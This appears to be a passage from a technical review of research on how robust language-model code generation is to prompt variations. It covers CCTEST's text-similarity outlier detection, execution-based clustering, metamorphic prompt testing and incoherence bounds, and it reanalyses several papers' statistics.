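| Code syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% | 71% | 57.1% | 3.8% | 93% |
| Layout | 54.9% | 35.4% | 36% | 57.1% | 40.3% | 29% |

(The original scores in the last two rows are higher because those prompts contain half of the solution.)

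In one failure, this model's code stopped removing lowercase letters and instead converted the whole string to lowercase when the function name changed from `remove_lowercase` to `removeLowercase`.

Faulty variants may explain part of the large drops for syntax, though. All nine models lost between 93% and 98% of their MBPP score, and a single variant with a misplaced `break`, like the one in the previous section, is enough to fail a task whatever the model writes. The drops also grew as Wang and colleagues raised the number of variants from one to ten, and then began to level off. They interpret this as better coverage of practical failures, but chance alone produces the same curve, as the example with 100 tasks shows.

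The measures can also rank models differently. When function names in HumanEval changed, a CodeGen model with 6 billion parameters had a worst-case score of 14.6%, against 9.8% for an InCoder model of the same size. Yet CodeGen lost 44% of its original score, while InCoder lost 36%. GPT-J had the lowest robust relative score, at 6%, but it solved only 12% of the original tasks and so had few correct solutions to lose. These differences support Wang and colleagues' recommendation to report all three measures.

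### When the formula needs working out

Sarker and colleagues used their formula mutations to test which tasks are fragile. They distinguish translation prompts, which supply a formula that the program only has to evaluate, from reasoning prompts, which require the model to derive something from the formula first. One pair of prompts gives the attraction between two bodies as $F = 9.8ab/d^2$. The translation task is to write a program that computes the force. The reasoning task is to write one that computes the work needed to move one body from $d = c$ to $d = e$, so the model has to integrate the formula to get $9.8ab(1/c - 1/e)$.

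The experiment covered eight set-ups and 33 prompts, with five generator runs per prompt. Four set-ups were plain models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and CodeLlama), and the others added one of two prompting methods to the GPT models. The average robustness degree was 83.80% for translation prompts and 42.86% for reasoning prompts. Much of this gap reflects the difficulty of the reasoning tasks themselves, so the losses relative to the original formulas are more informative. These were about 8% for translation and 30% for reasoning. The losses grew with syntactic distance. GPT-3.5 lost 9.52% on average with each further mutation, while GPT-4o lost 3.45% when prompted to reason step by step.

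In about 150 cases, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a program that never read its input, and CodeLlama did so in about 600. Both models also sometimes answered in Python or C++ when the prompt asked for C. These errors are unrelated to the mathematics, so they lower both models' scores whatever the formula looks like.

The choice of mutations matters as much as their number. GPT-3.5 scored 30.17% on reasoning prompts when Sarker and colleagues drew mutations at random, and 14.64% when they drew only from the half that had hurt its performance most in an earlier trial. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model trained to reason before answering, lost only 1.95% under the same attack with five mutations. The attack was tuned on GPT-3.5, so one tuned on o4-mini might hurt its performance more, but the difference between the two models is large.

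### Translating whole programs

Weiss and colleagues come closest to the noise control described above. They ran their C-to-Rust translator 20 times on 50 unchanged C files, then on files altered by each of their 51 rewrites. The translator, GPT-4o mini, had up to five attempts per file and received compiler errors and failed comparisons as feedback between attempts. On the unchanged files, pass@5 was 0.79.

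The scores for most rewrites clustered around this baseline. The clear exception was a rewrite in which a language model moved blocks of code into separate functions. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the more complex control flow made translation harder. Part of any small loss came from the testing itself, because setting up the comparison between the C and Rust programs failed in 1.3% of cases for unchanged files and 2.0% for files with non-random rewrites.

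They then drew 10,000 random sets of 20 runs with different rewrites and computed the worst, mean and best result for each file. The mean was practically the same as the baseline, and 0.01 lower when the translator had only one attempt, but the worst and best results were far apart. Reporting only the worst case would have made the translator look fragile, even though the rewrites did no harm on average.

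This fits the contrast between translation and reasoning prompts. A C file completely specifies the behaviour of the Rust program, so the model has less to infer. Renaming a variable or swapping a loop leaves that information intact. The result may not carry over to prompts in plain English, which usually leave more unspecified.

### Rewrites that alter the task

In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 100 LeetCode programming problems. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each problem in seven ways, for example as a story, as a game, in the vocabulary of another field, or with added "distracting constraints". By the team's own check, some of the rewrites were not faithful to the original meaning, although the paper describes them as faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another of the nine models, scored how well each rewrite preserved the task. Stories averaged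 8.89 out of 10, but distracting constraints averaged only 3.82. In the scoring guide, 4 to 5 means major logical shifts, and 1 to 3 means that the core task has changed.

One example of a distracting constraint is that the input is a palindrome. A program that relies on this and reads only half the input would be correct for the rewritten problem but fail the original tests.

Two of the seven prompt rewrites deliberately reverse the goal, but the tests often still expected the original answer, so scores on these two are a poor measure of robustness. For example, one rewrite changed the task from counting passengers older than 60 to counting those aged 60 or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the new instruction and failed, while Qwen2.5-Coder ignored it and passed.

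The figures for the other rewrites conflict with each other. The headline table gives overall accuracy, and further tables give accuracy for easy, medium and hard problems. The percentages imply 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard problems, which makes it possible to recount the totals. For the unchanged problems, the recount matches the published totals exactly. For the rewritten problems, it gives much lower numbers:

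| Model | Unchanged | Story, headline | Story, recounted | Distracting constraints, headline | Distracting constraints, recounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 97.4% | 94% | 95.5% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 63.4% | 41% | 47.9% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-14B | 88% | 91.2% | 81% | 83.8% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83% | 90.4% | 80% | 88.8% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59% | 79.7% | 61% | 65.0% | 43% |
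| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 44.7% | 22% | 37.6% | 17% |

Roh and colleagues stress that some rewrites improved accuracy, by as much as 35.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B when the examples in the problem changed. In the recount, that gain is 12 points, seven of the nine models did worse on stories than on the original problems, and all nine did worse with distracting constraints. Each model wrote one program per problem, and Roh and colleagues report no repeated runs of the unchanged problems, so shifts of two or three points may be noise.

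Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drop is too large for that to explain, and at least some of its errors came on problems whose logic the rewrite had preserved. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest number of increments after which every three consecutive numbers include one that reaches a threshold. When the rewrite turned the numbers into task priorities, the model restated the rule correctly but wrote a program that raised every number to the threshold. The program returned 13 for an input where 3 increments are enough.

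### Writing out the reasoning first

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write down intermediate steps before the code. GPT-4o with such a prompt did best in the formula experiments, but the advantage does not seem to be general. Liu, Song and colleagues (*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, 2026) compared prompts with and without chain-of-thought for six models on two sets of harder tasks, MHPP and BigCodeBench. They altered only the docstrings in the prompts, changing characters, words or sentences. Whether written reasoning helped depended on the model, the task and how explicit the prompt was. The two ways of prompting were also vulnerable to different kinds of change.

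In one of their examples, irregular capital letters in the prompt for a scheduling task led Qwen2.5-Coder to use a different algorithm, although the task was the same. It wrote a short program that sorts all tasks by duration from the original prompt, and a longer one that simulates a clock from the variant. The example doesn't show a loss of accuracy, because both programs are faulty as printed. The first ignores when tasks arrive, and the second never removes a finished task from its list, so its loop never ends.

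Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's early uncertainty, meaning how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens, predicts a wrong program. They found it to be a weak predictor. Given one failed and one successful attempt, it identifies the failure 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Distance to the first failure

A developer may care less about how many variants fail than about how far a description can drift before one does. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, define two distances for an original prompt $t$, using some measure $d$ of how much two descriptions differ:

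$$\Delta(t) = \min\{d(x,t) : \text{the model fails on } x\} \qquad \nabla(t) = \max\{d(x,t) : x \text{ is safe}\}$$

A variant $x$ is safe if the model succeeds on it and on every variant closer to $t$. Suppose the variants lie at distances 1, 2, 4 and 7, and the model fails only at 4. The distance to failure is then 4 and the safe distance is 2. Both numbers are necessary because descriptions, unlike images, do not vary continuously, so there may be no variant to test between the two distances. To find both, a program sorts the variants by distance and tests the model on each in order until it fails on one. The program then averages each distance over all tasks.

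This saves many calls to the model, but a single chance failure ends the search. If every program had a 20% chance of failing regardless of the wording, the first failure would come at the fifth variant on average. The trivial generator is also a loophole again, because in the general definition a model fails on a variant when it behaves differently than on the original. A generator that always printed 0 would never fail, so the search would never stop.

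Paul and colleagues could rank four models with confidence and found them less robust on more complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading. Those models, Gemini-pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B, are all several generations old. The newest models with scores quoted above, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came out in 2025. Weiss and colleagues also tested the later GPT-5 mini, but only on unchanged code. None of these scores measures how much accuracy a model released in 2026 loses when its prompt changes, and o4-mini's small loss is a reason not to assume that the older, larger drops still apply.

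## Comparing outputs as text

Most of the measures in the previous section count correct programs, so they need tests or a reference program. CCTEST, the tool that supplied the nine code transformations described earlier, needs neither. Li and colleagues compare the text of a generator's completions for a prompt and its variants, and they treat a completion that looks unlike the rest as a probable fault. They describe CCTEST as the first systematic framework for testing code completion systems without access to the model. A second step, which they call repair, uses the same comparison to choose a completion for the user.

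### Scoring a pair of completions

CCTEST scores each pair of completions by edit similarity. The score comes from the Levenshtein distance $d$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. One common way to convert this into a similarity between 0 and 1 is to divide by the length of the longer text:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

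This can be misleading, as the programs from the odd-numbers example show. Program A, which is correct, and program C, which is wrong, differ in one of 69 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 1/69, or 0.99. Program B is also correct but has only 40 characters. Turning A into B takes at least 29 edits, so their similarity is at most 0.58. By this measure, A is much closer to the wrong program than to the other correct one.

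Li and colleagues considered comparing syntax trees instead, but found this much slower, and the results were often vague because most completions have about ten lines or fewer. They also report that completions whose text differed greatly generally differed in structure too. This supports using text to find completions that look different, but it doesn't help with pairs like A and C.

The transformations themselves can also lower the similarity. When a variant renames `b` to `Add_Param_b`, a completion that correctly uses the new name gains ten characters each time the name occurs. Li and colleagues do not describe restoring the old names before the comparison.

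### Finding the outliers

CCTEST scores every pair of completions for one program, normalises the scores and takes their median. It then counts how many of each completion's scores fall below the median. A completion is an outlier if its count reaches a threshold $T$.

Suppose four completions have these similarities (the numbers are made up):

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
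| 2 | 0.9 | – | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | – | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |

The median of the six scores is 0.75. Completions 1, 2 and 3 each have one score below the median, and completion 4 has three. Only completion 4 is an outlier at $T = 3$, but all four completions are outliers at $T = 1$.

If completions are flagged by how many of their scores fall below the median, a low threshold will nearly always flag too many, because about half of all scores fall below the median however good the completions are. Ten completions form 45 pairs. If 22 of those pairs score below the median, each completion has 4.4 low scores on average, since each pair's score counts for both of its completions.

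Li and colleagues describe the threshold inconsistently. Their pseudocode flags a completion with at least $T$ low scores, but one sentence of their text requires more than $T$. The pseudocode must be right for $T = 9$, the setting they recommend, because each completion is compared with at most nine others.

Even then, Li and colleagues cannot have applied the rule literally. A completion can have nine low scores only if its program has all nine variants. The boolean rewrite worked on 38 LeetCode functions and the operator rewrite on 153 CodeSearchNet functions, so at most 191 of the 2,910 programs have all nine. Those programs would give at most 1,910 completions per system, but at $T = 9$ the paper counts 2,477 outliers for Copilot, the system with the fewest. Li and colleagues presumably adjusted the rule for programs with fewer variants, but they do not explain how.

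### The experiment

Li and colleagues used 613 LeetCode solutions and 2,297 functions from CodeSearchNet as test programs. These programs and their 19,898 variants made 22,808 prompts. The researchers gave each prompt to eight systems, for 182,464 inputs in all. The systems were Copilot and seven open models with between 110 million and 6 billion parameters. To limit random variation, the researchers turned off sampling in the open models and took only Copilot's top suggestion.

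Two authors then manually checked a sample of 100 outliers per system at each threshold. Precision is the share they accepted as real outliers.

| $T$ | Outliers | Share of inputs | Accepted, out of 800 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169,691 | 93% | 216 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 145,655 | 80% | 342 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 116,858 | 64% | 429 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 78,802 | 43% | 537 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 33,540 | 18% | 689 | 0.86 |

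At $T = 9$, outliers made up 10.86% of Copilot's completions. For the open models, the share ranged from 16% for GPT-J to 22% for the smallest CodeParrot model. Another 58 inputs produced no completion, 41 of them with Copilot.

Li and colleagues call the outliers erroneous, but the two reviewers only judged whether a completion stood out from the others and did not test whether its program worked. A precision of 0.86 therefore means that a reviewer usually agreed that the completion looked odd, not that 86% of the outliers were faulty programs.

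The unchanged prompts produced 3,008 of the outliers at $T = 9$. A user would have received these completions even without the variants. The outlier rate per prompt was 12.9% for the unchanged prompts and 19.2% for the variants.

### Two causes of false alarms

The reviewers checked 800 outliers at $T = 9$ and rejected 111. In 59% of the rejected cases, nearly all the completions for the program were identical and one differed slightly. When nine of ten completions are identical, 36 of the 45 pairs have a similarity of 1, so the median is also 1. The tenth completion then scores below the median against all nine others, even if it differs only by a space. The rule has no minimum difference. Adding one, such as also requiring a similarity below 0.9, would remove many of these false alarms.

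In another 26% of the rejected cases, the completions had no majority form. The prompt was vague, most of the completions differed from each other, and the reviewers saw no reason to single one out. The median still splits the scores in half, so the least similar completion can get enough low scores to count as an outlier. For a tester, a set with no majority is worth reporting as a whole, because it suggests that the prompt is too vague or that the model cannot do the task.

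### How many outliers the method misses

Recall is the share of all real outliers that the method finds. To estimate it at each threshold, Li and colleagues also checked 800 completions that CCTEST had not flagged. At $T = 9$, they found 104 real outliers among these. They calculated recall as 689/(689 + 104), or 0.87.

This calculation treats the two samples as if they represented equally large groups. In fact, CCTEST flagged 33,540 completions at $T = 9$ and left 148,924 unflagged. Each missed outlier in the sample therefore stands for over four times as many completions as each accepted one. The following correction is not in the paper by Li and colleagues, but it uses their numbers:

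$$\text{found} \approx 33{,}540 \times \frac{689}{800} \approx 28{,}900 \qquad \text{missed} \approx 148{,}924 \times \frac{104}{800} \approx 19{,}400$$

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{28{,}900}{28{,}900 + 19{,}400} \approx 0.60$$

Applying the same correction at the other thresholds changes which threshold looks best. Li and colleagues recommend $T = 9$ partly because it has the highest F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

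| $T$ | Missed, out of 800 | Recall, reported | Recall, corrected | F1, reported | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 38 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 70 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 104 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

After the correction, $T = 7$ does slightly better than $T = 9$. A tester who has to read every outlier may still prefer $T = 9$ for its precision, even though it misses about two in five.

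The corrected figures are rough. The number of real outliers should not depend on $T$, but the estimate from the samples is about 46,000 at $T = 1$ and 68,000 at $T = 5$. Sampling error is too small to explain this difference, so the reviewers probably applied different standards to different samples. They also checked the same number of completions from every system, although some systems had many more outliers than others.

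Part of the loss at $T = 9$ follows from the rule itself. If a generator gives six similar completions and four bad ones, the rule has to miss at least one of the four. To catch them all, each would have to score low against every other completion, which would put 30 of the 45 pairs below the median, and only about half can be. The rule also misses any mistake that all ten completions share, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a general weakness of this kind of testing.

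### Choosing a completion to return

In the repair step, CCTEST drops the outliers and selects the completion closest to what Li and colleagues call the "average appearance" of the rest. It computes $\hat{s}$, the mean similarity over all remaining pairs, and $\bar{s}_i$, the mean similarity of each completion $i$ to the others. It then returns the completion for which $|\bar{s}_i - \hat{s}|$ is smallest.

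This differs from returning the most central completion, the one with the highest mean similarity to the others. Suppose $T$ is high enough for all four completions in the earlier example to remain. Their overall mean similarity is 0.70.

| Completion | Mean similarity to the others | Difference from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

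The rule returns completion 3, although completion 1 is the most central. The overall mean is always the average of the completions' individual means, so the rule favors a completion of middling similarity over one that closely resembles all the others.

Dropping outliers first reduces the problem. Without completion 4, the overall mean rises to 0.83. Completions 1 and 2 then tie at 0.85 and completion 3 averages 0.80, so the rule returns 1 or 2. But returning the completion with the highest mean would be simpler and wouldn't depend on how well the outlier step worked.

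The chosen completion can also come from a variant. If the completion refers to `Param1` where the user's function has `b`, someone has to change the name back before the code will run.

### What the gains measure

To evaluate the repair step, Li and colleagues compared completions with the held-back second half of the original function. At $T = 9$, the returned completions scored about 40% higher in BLEU than the original completions and 67% higher in edit similarity, averaged over the eight systems and both datasets.

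Both gains are relative to the starting score. A rise in edit similarity from 0.30 to 0.50 is a 67% gain, and so is a rise from 0.54 to 0.90. Li and colleagues give only the ratios, so it is hard to tell how good the returned completions were. The gains also varied widely. On the LeetCode functions, edit similarity rose by 4.77% for Copilot and by 102.3% for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters.

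Some transformations contributed much more to repair than others. Of the 40.20% gain in BLEU on LeetCode, 10.80 points came from completions of variants with an added print statement, the most of any transformation. The operator rewrite contributed 7.12 points, although it applied to fewer than half of the functions and had exposed few outliers. The boolean rewrite contributed only 0.27 points.

Li and colleagues also asked twelve people, four industrial developers and eight researchers, to rate the original and repaired completions for 60 prompts from 1 (not satisfying at all) to 5 (fully satisfying). Six people rated each pair without knowing which was which. The average was 2.32 for the originals and 3.16 for the repaired versions, and the raters considered the repaired version worse in only 2.2% of cases. This is better evidence than the similarity scores because people judged the code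 directly, but an average of 3.16 is just above the middle of the scale.

These results do not show that repair produced more correct programs, because Li and colleagues did not run the completions. They say that CCTEST cannot guarantee correct behaviour. Similarity to the held-back code is a weak substitute, and they reject it as a test for that reason. In their example, Copilot and the original author both solve a tree problem correctly, one with recursive calls and the other with a helper function. A test that required similar text would raise a false alarm, and the same difference would lower Copilot's repair score.

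### Why not test the programs?

Li and colleagues deliberately chose textual consistency over functional tests. They argue that a completion system is meant to help programmers, not replace them, so strict correctness may not be its main design goal. A user can easily fix a small arithmetic error in an otherwise useful suggestion. On this view, a good system should give similar suggestions for prompts that look the same to a person, and a sudden change in its output is itself a defect.

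Comparing outputs as text makes some sense for short suggestions that a programmer reads before accepting, because a suggestion that changes completely when a variable is renamed is confusing, whether or not the code works.

But small errors are easy to fix only once someone has noticed them, and a textual comparison makes an error like the one in program C hard to see. The argument also gets weaker as programmers read less of the code before running it. Edit similarity can show that a generator's suggestions are unstable, but calling a program faulty requires evidence about what it does.

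### Ten queries for one completion

CCTEST may query the generator up to ten times to return one completion, once with the original prompt and once with each variant. It averaged 7.8 queries in the experiment because many transformations did not apply. On a server with four GPUs, a single completion took 35 GPU seconds on average, and the set of completions for one function took about 82 GPU seconds in parallel. Making the variants added 2.7 seconds of CPU time, and comparing the completions added 1.1 seconds.

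Generation therefore accounts for nearly all the overhead. Li and colleagues concede that this would slow down interactive use, but consider it acceptable given the improvement in quality. They point out that confusing completions already burden users, and at $T = 9$ these make up about one in nine of Copilot's completions. But a user who pays per query would have to buy up to nine extra queries for every completion to avoid them, so they suggest that the service provider might run the method instead.

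### Later uses of text and syntax trees

Li and colleagues did not compare completions from different systems. Some systems write long blocks and others a few lines, so their completions would have low similarity even when both are correct. In *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles*, Mahmud, Duan and Yang (2025) tried to avoid this problem by comparing structure. They collected one program from each of 14 models and scored every pair with two parts of CodeBLEU, a similarity measure for code. One part compares syntax trees, and the other compares how values pass between variables. They then returned the program with the highest total similarity to the others.

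Structure turned out to be misleading too. In their example, two correct binary searches, one with a loop and one recursive, have a syntax similarity of only 0.6. A faulty recursive version also gets a relatively high score because it is built in almost the same way. Yet it cannot find 3 in the list [3], and it calls itself without end when searching for 3 in [1, 3]. Mahmud and colleagues therefore added a comparison of behaviour. These are the shares of problems they solved on HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench, a harder set:

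| Basis for selection | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, the best single model | 83.5% | 43.4% |
| Structure only | 85.9% | 49.5% |
| Behaviour only | 89.6% | 47.9% |
| Both, with equal weight | 90.2% | 50.2% |

Structural similarity was useful even without executing the code, and on LiveCodeBench it did slightly better than behavioural similarity, by only about eight of 511 problems. The HumanEval figures are uncertain by a few points, because another table lists 89.0% for the same structural weights, which matches neither row that uses structure.

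Comparing structure can also show that a program uses a different algorithm from the one requested, even when its outputs are correct. If the task asks for a binary search, a program that checks every element in turn may return the same answers as the binary searches, but its syntax tree clearly differs from theirs.

In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing a typical text yields more correct programs, which the CCTEST experiments did not measure. Their models reconstruct C source code from compiled programs, and they counted a candidate as correct only if it compiled and passed its tests. From pools of 100 candidates, they chose the one most similar to the others in wording and structure. On a C version of HumanEval, with a rough reconstruction by the tool Ghidra as input, 71.6% of these choices were correct, compared with 68.2% of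 random picks. With assembly code as input, the share rose from 47.0% to 51.9%, and on functions from GitHub it rose from 69.5% to 72.5%.

On the HumanEval programs, textual agreement recovered only about 15% of the possible improvement, since a perfect choice from the same pools would have reached 92.7% and 80.4%. Mächtle and colleagues also tried ranking candidates by their edit similarity to the input, but on the GitHub functions with Ghidra's reconstruction as input, this did no better than a random pick. The size of the gains may not carry over to writing code from a description, because in decompilation the compiled program already fixes the behaviour.

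Other work compares syntax trees after removing superficial differences. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) renames variables, strips docstrings and groups programs whose trees then match. This method scores two to three points below the best execution-based rule because it cannot group programs that behave the same but are structured differently.

*EffiPair* (2026) uses structural similarity only to find pairs of programs worth comparing for speed. It counts how often each of 132 types of syntax-tree node occurs in a program and pairs programs whose counts have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. Programs A and C would score exactly 1, because they differ only in whether a constant is 0 or 1. This is acceptable because the score is used to choose which programs to time against each other and is not meant to identify the correct one.

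## Comparing outputs by running them

Programs A and C from the odd-numbers example have almost identical text, but running both on one well-chosen list shows that they behave differently. To compare candidates by behaviour, a tester chooses a fixed set of inputs, runs every candidate on all of them, and records each result, error or timeout. Each candidate's record is its execution fingerprint. Candidates with the same fingerprint form a behavioural cluster.

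| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 8, 7, 1] | 12 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| [30, 13, 24, 321] | 0 | 0 | 334 | 54 |

After the first two inputs, A, B and D form one cluster, although D is wrong. The third input moves D into a cluster of its own.

The number of inputs a tester needs depends on how often two programs differ. If they differ on a share $\delta$ of all inputs, then $m$ random inputs miss the difference with probability $(1-\delta)^m$, as Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) point out in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*. For $\delta = 0.05$, ten inputs miss it 60% of the time and a hundred inputs 0.6% of the time. Thousands of random inputs could miss an error that appears only for the empty list.

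The inputs must also be valid for the task. The odd-numbers problem is about whole numbers, and A and B always agree on those. For the list [1.5], A returns 0 and B returns 1.5, so a test that used this input would report a fault where there is none.

### Metamorphic prompt testing

Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, combined this comparison with paraphrased prompts. Their method checks one program, the one that the generator writes for the original prompt, in four steps:

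1. The model paraphrases the description in the prompt. The function's signature and worked examples stay as they are, so that all the programs accept the same inputs and the examples still define the same task.
2. The model writes one program for the original prompt (the target) and one for each paraphrase.
3. A fuzzer, a tool that keeps altering inputs to reach parts of a program it has not yet run, produces 20 inputs for the target.
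4. The method runs all the programs on these inputs. A paraphrase program counts as different if it disagrees with the target on any input, and the method raises an alarm if more than half of them are different.

The majority rule in step 4 allows for the occasional bad paraphrase.

Wang and Zhu tested a GPT-4 model from late 2023 on the 164 HumanEval problems, and it wrote 24 wrong programs. With five paraphrases per problem, the method flagged 18 of the 24 wrong programs (75%) and 12 of the 140 correct ones (8.6%). A stricter rule, which flagged a program for any difference, flagged 83% of the wrong programs but also 22% of the correct ones.

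They also ran a baseline that sent the unchanged prompt five times instead of the paraphrases. It caught 58% of the wrong programs and falsely flagged 7.1% of the correct ones, so most of the detection came from repeated sampling. Paraphrasing caught about four more wrong programs, too few to show how large its benefit is.

The missed faults mostly came from paraphrases that were too similar to the original, so the model repeated its mistake. The false alarms mostly came from paraphrases that resembled each other but not the original. In one example, the original prompt asks the program to remove all elements that occur more than once, while the paraphrases ask it to eliminate "any repeating integers" or "any duplicate integers". For the input [1, 2, 2, 3], the correct output under the original wording is [1, 3], but many programmers would take the paraphrases to mean [1, 2, 3]. Wang and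 Zhu blame the similarity among the paraphrases, but the more basic problem is that the paraphrases changed the task.

### What an alarm is worth

Of the 30 alarms, 18 were right, a precision of 60%. This figure depends on how many programs are wrong to begin with. If the method detects a share $r$ of wrong programs and flags a share $f$ of correct ones, and a share $w$ of all programs is wrong, then

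$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,w}{r\,w + f\,(1-w)}$$

On HumanEval, $w$ was 24/164, or 14.6%. Suppose a better generator writes only 3% wrong programs and the other two rates stay the same. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.75 \times 0.03}{0.75 \times 0.03 + 0.086 \times 0.97} \approx 0.21$$

Among 1,000 programs, the method would raise about 106 alarms, about 83 of them false. The two rates would probably change, since a better generator's outputs may disagree less often on easy tasks and its remaining errors may be harder to find. But a method with a fixed rate of false alarms becomes less useful as generators improve.

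Wang and Zhu also write that rejecting the flagged programs would raise GPT-4's accuracy from 85.4% to 89.0%. However, 89.0% is the share of programs that the method classified correctly, (18 + 128)/164, not the share of the remaining programs that are correct. A user who discarded all 30 flagged programs would keep 134, of which 128 (95.5%) are correct, and would have no program for the other 30 tasks.

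### Incoherence and its bound

Metamorphic prompt testing gives a verdict on one program but no guarantee about the generator. Valentin and colleagues designed incoherence to provide one. Let $\Pi$, $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ be independently generated programs for one task, $X$ an input drawn at random from a distribution that represents normal use, and $f$ the correct function. The error $E$ and the incoherence $I$ are

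$$E = P\big(\Pi(X) \neq f(X)\big) \qquad\qquad I = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq \Pi_2(X)\big)$$

Only $E$ requires knowledge of $f$. The bound mentioned earlier, $I \leq 2E$, has a short proof. A disagreement means that at least one program is wrong, and the probability of that is no greater than the sum of the two separate probabilities:

$$I \leq P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq f(X)\big) + P\big(\Pi_2(X) \neq f(X)\big) = 2E$$

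The proof assumes that each input has exactly one correct output, which some tasks do not satisfy.

$E$ is an average over inputs, so it can be much smaller than the share of faulty programs. A generator whose programs all fail on 1% of inputs has an error of 0.01, although none of its programs is fully correct. Valentin and colleagues also prove the same inequality for whole programs. The probability that two generated programs differ on at least one input is at most twice the probability that a generated program is not fully correct.

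### How many draws are enough

To look for incoherence, a tester generates two new programs and a new input, compares the two outputs, and repeats this until the outputs differ or the budget runs out. If the incoherence is at least $\varepsilon$, then $N$ independent draws all miss it with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To keep this below $\delta$, the tester needs

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

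For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, this is 59 draws. If two programs disagree on at least 5% of inputs on average, 59 draws will reveal a disagreement at least 95% of the time. Estimating the incoherence to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes $\lceil \ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2) \rceil = 738$ draws.

Each draw uses two new programs, so 59 draws require 118 calls to the model. To save money, Valentin and colleagues generate a fixed pool of ten programs per task and draw pairs from it, with 1,000 inputs. These draws are independent samples of the pool but not of the generator, because they reuse the same ten programs. More inputs make the estimate for the pool more precise but add no information about other programs the generator might have written.

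Suppose that 5% of a generator's programs are wrong on every input and the rest are correct. A pool of ten has a 60% chance of containing no wrong program ($0.95^{10}$), in which case no number of inputs will reveal a disagreement. With 59 fresh pairs of programs, the chance of missing the fault is below 1%. The sample bound therefore doesn't apply to the published experiment, although a disagreement within the pool still proves that at least one of its programs is wrong.

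Drawing pairs from the pool also lowers the estimate. One draw in ten compares a program with itself, so the measured incoherence is on average 90% of the true value.

### When wrong programs agree

The inequality limits how large the incoherence can be for a given error, but low incoherence does not imply low error. A generator can have a high error and almost no incoherence if its wrong programs all make the same mistake.

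Take a single input for which a share $E$ of programs is wrong, and suppose that all the wrong programs return the same output. Two programs then disagree only if one is right and the other is wrong. This can happen in two orders, so

$$I = E(1-E) + (1-E)E = 2E(1-E)$$

At the other extreme, every wrong program returns a different output. Two programs then agree only if both are right, and $I = 1-(1-E)^2$.

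| Error $E$ | $I$, same wrong output | $I$, all wrong outputs different |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

An incoherence of 0.18 is compatible with an error of either 0.1 or 0.9. The inequality guarantees only that the error is at least 0.09, which is of little help when the error is 0.9.

### The experiment with 16 models

For their experiment, Valentin and colleagues used HumanEval and 426 hand-checked MBPP problems. They made the inputs by altering each benchmark's test inputs, for example by adding one to a number or duplicating an entry in a list. They counted a task as faulty if any output in the sample differed from the reference program's.

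The average detection rates given earlier are 69% for MBPP and 66% for HumanEval. Among tasks without any disagreement, the mean error was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% across all tasks. False alarms are impossible because a program counts as wrong whenever its output differs from the reference's, even on an altered input that the description never covered.

The gain from larger pools comes from GPT-4o alone:

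| Programs per task | Faulty tasks detected, MBPP | Faulty tasks detected, HumanEval | Cost, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | 70% | $8.81 |
| 25 | 77% | 83% | $22.03 |
| 50 | 81% | 82% | $43.95 |

The eight-point gain from 50 programs mentioned earlier fits the MBPP figures, and on HumanEval the gain was 11 points. Two programs are enough to reveal a third or more of the faulty tasks, and each further program adds less. Raising the temperature was a cheaper way to detect more faulty tasks than generating more programs. Going from 0.2 to 1 increased the share of faulty MBPP tasks revealed by GPT-4o's programs from 54% to 81%, for almost the same cost.

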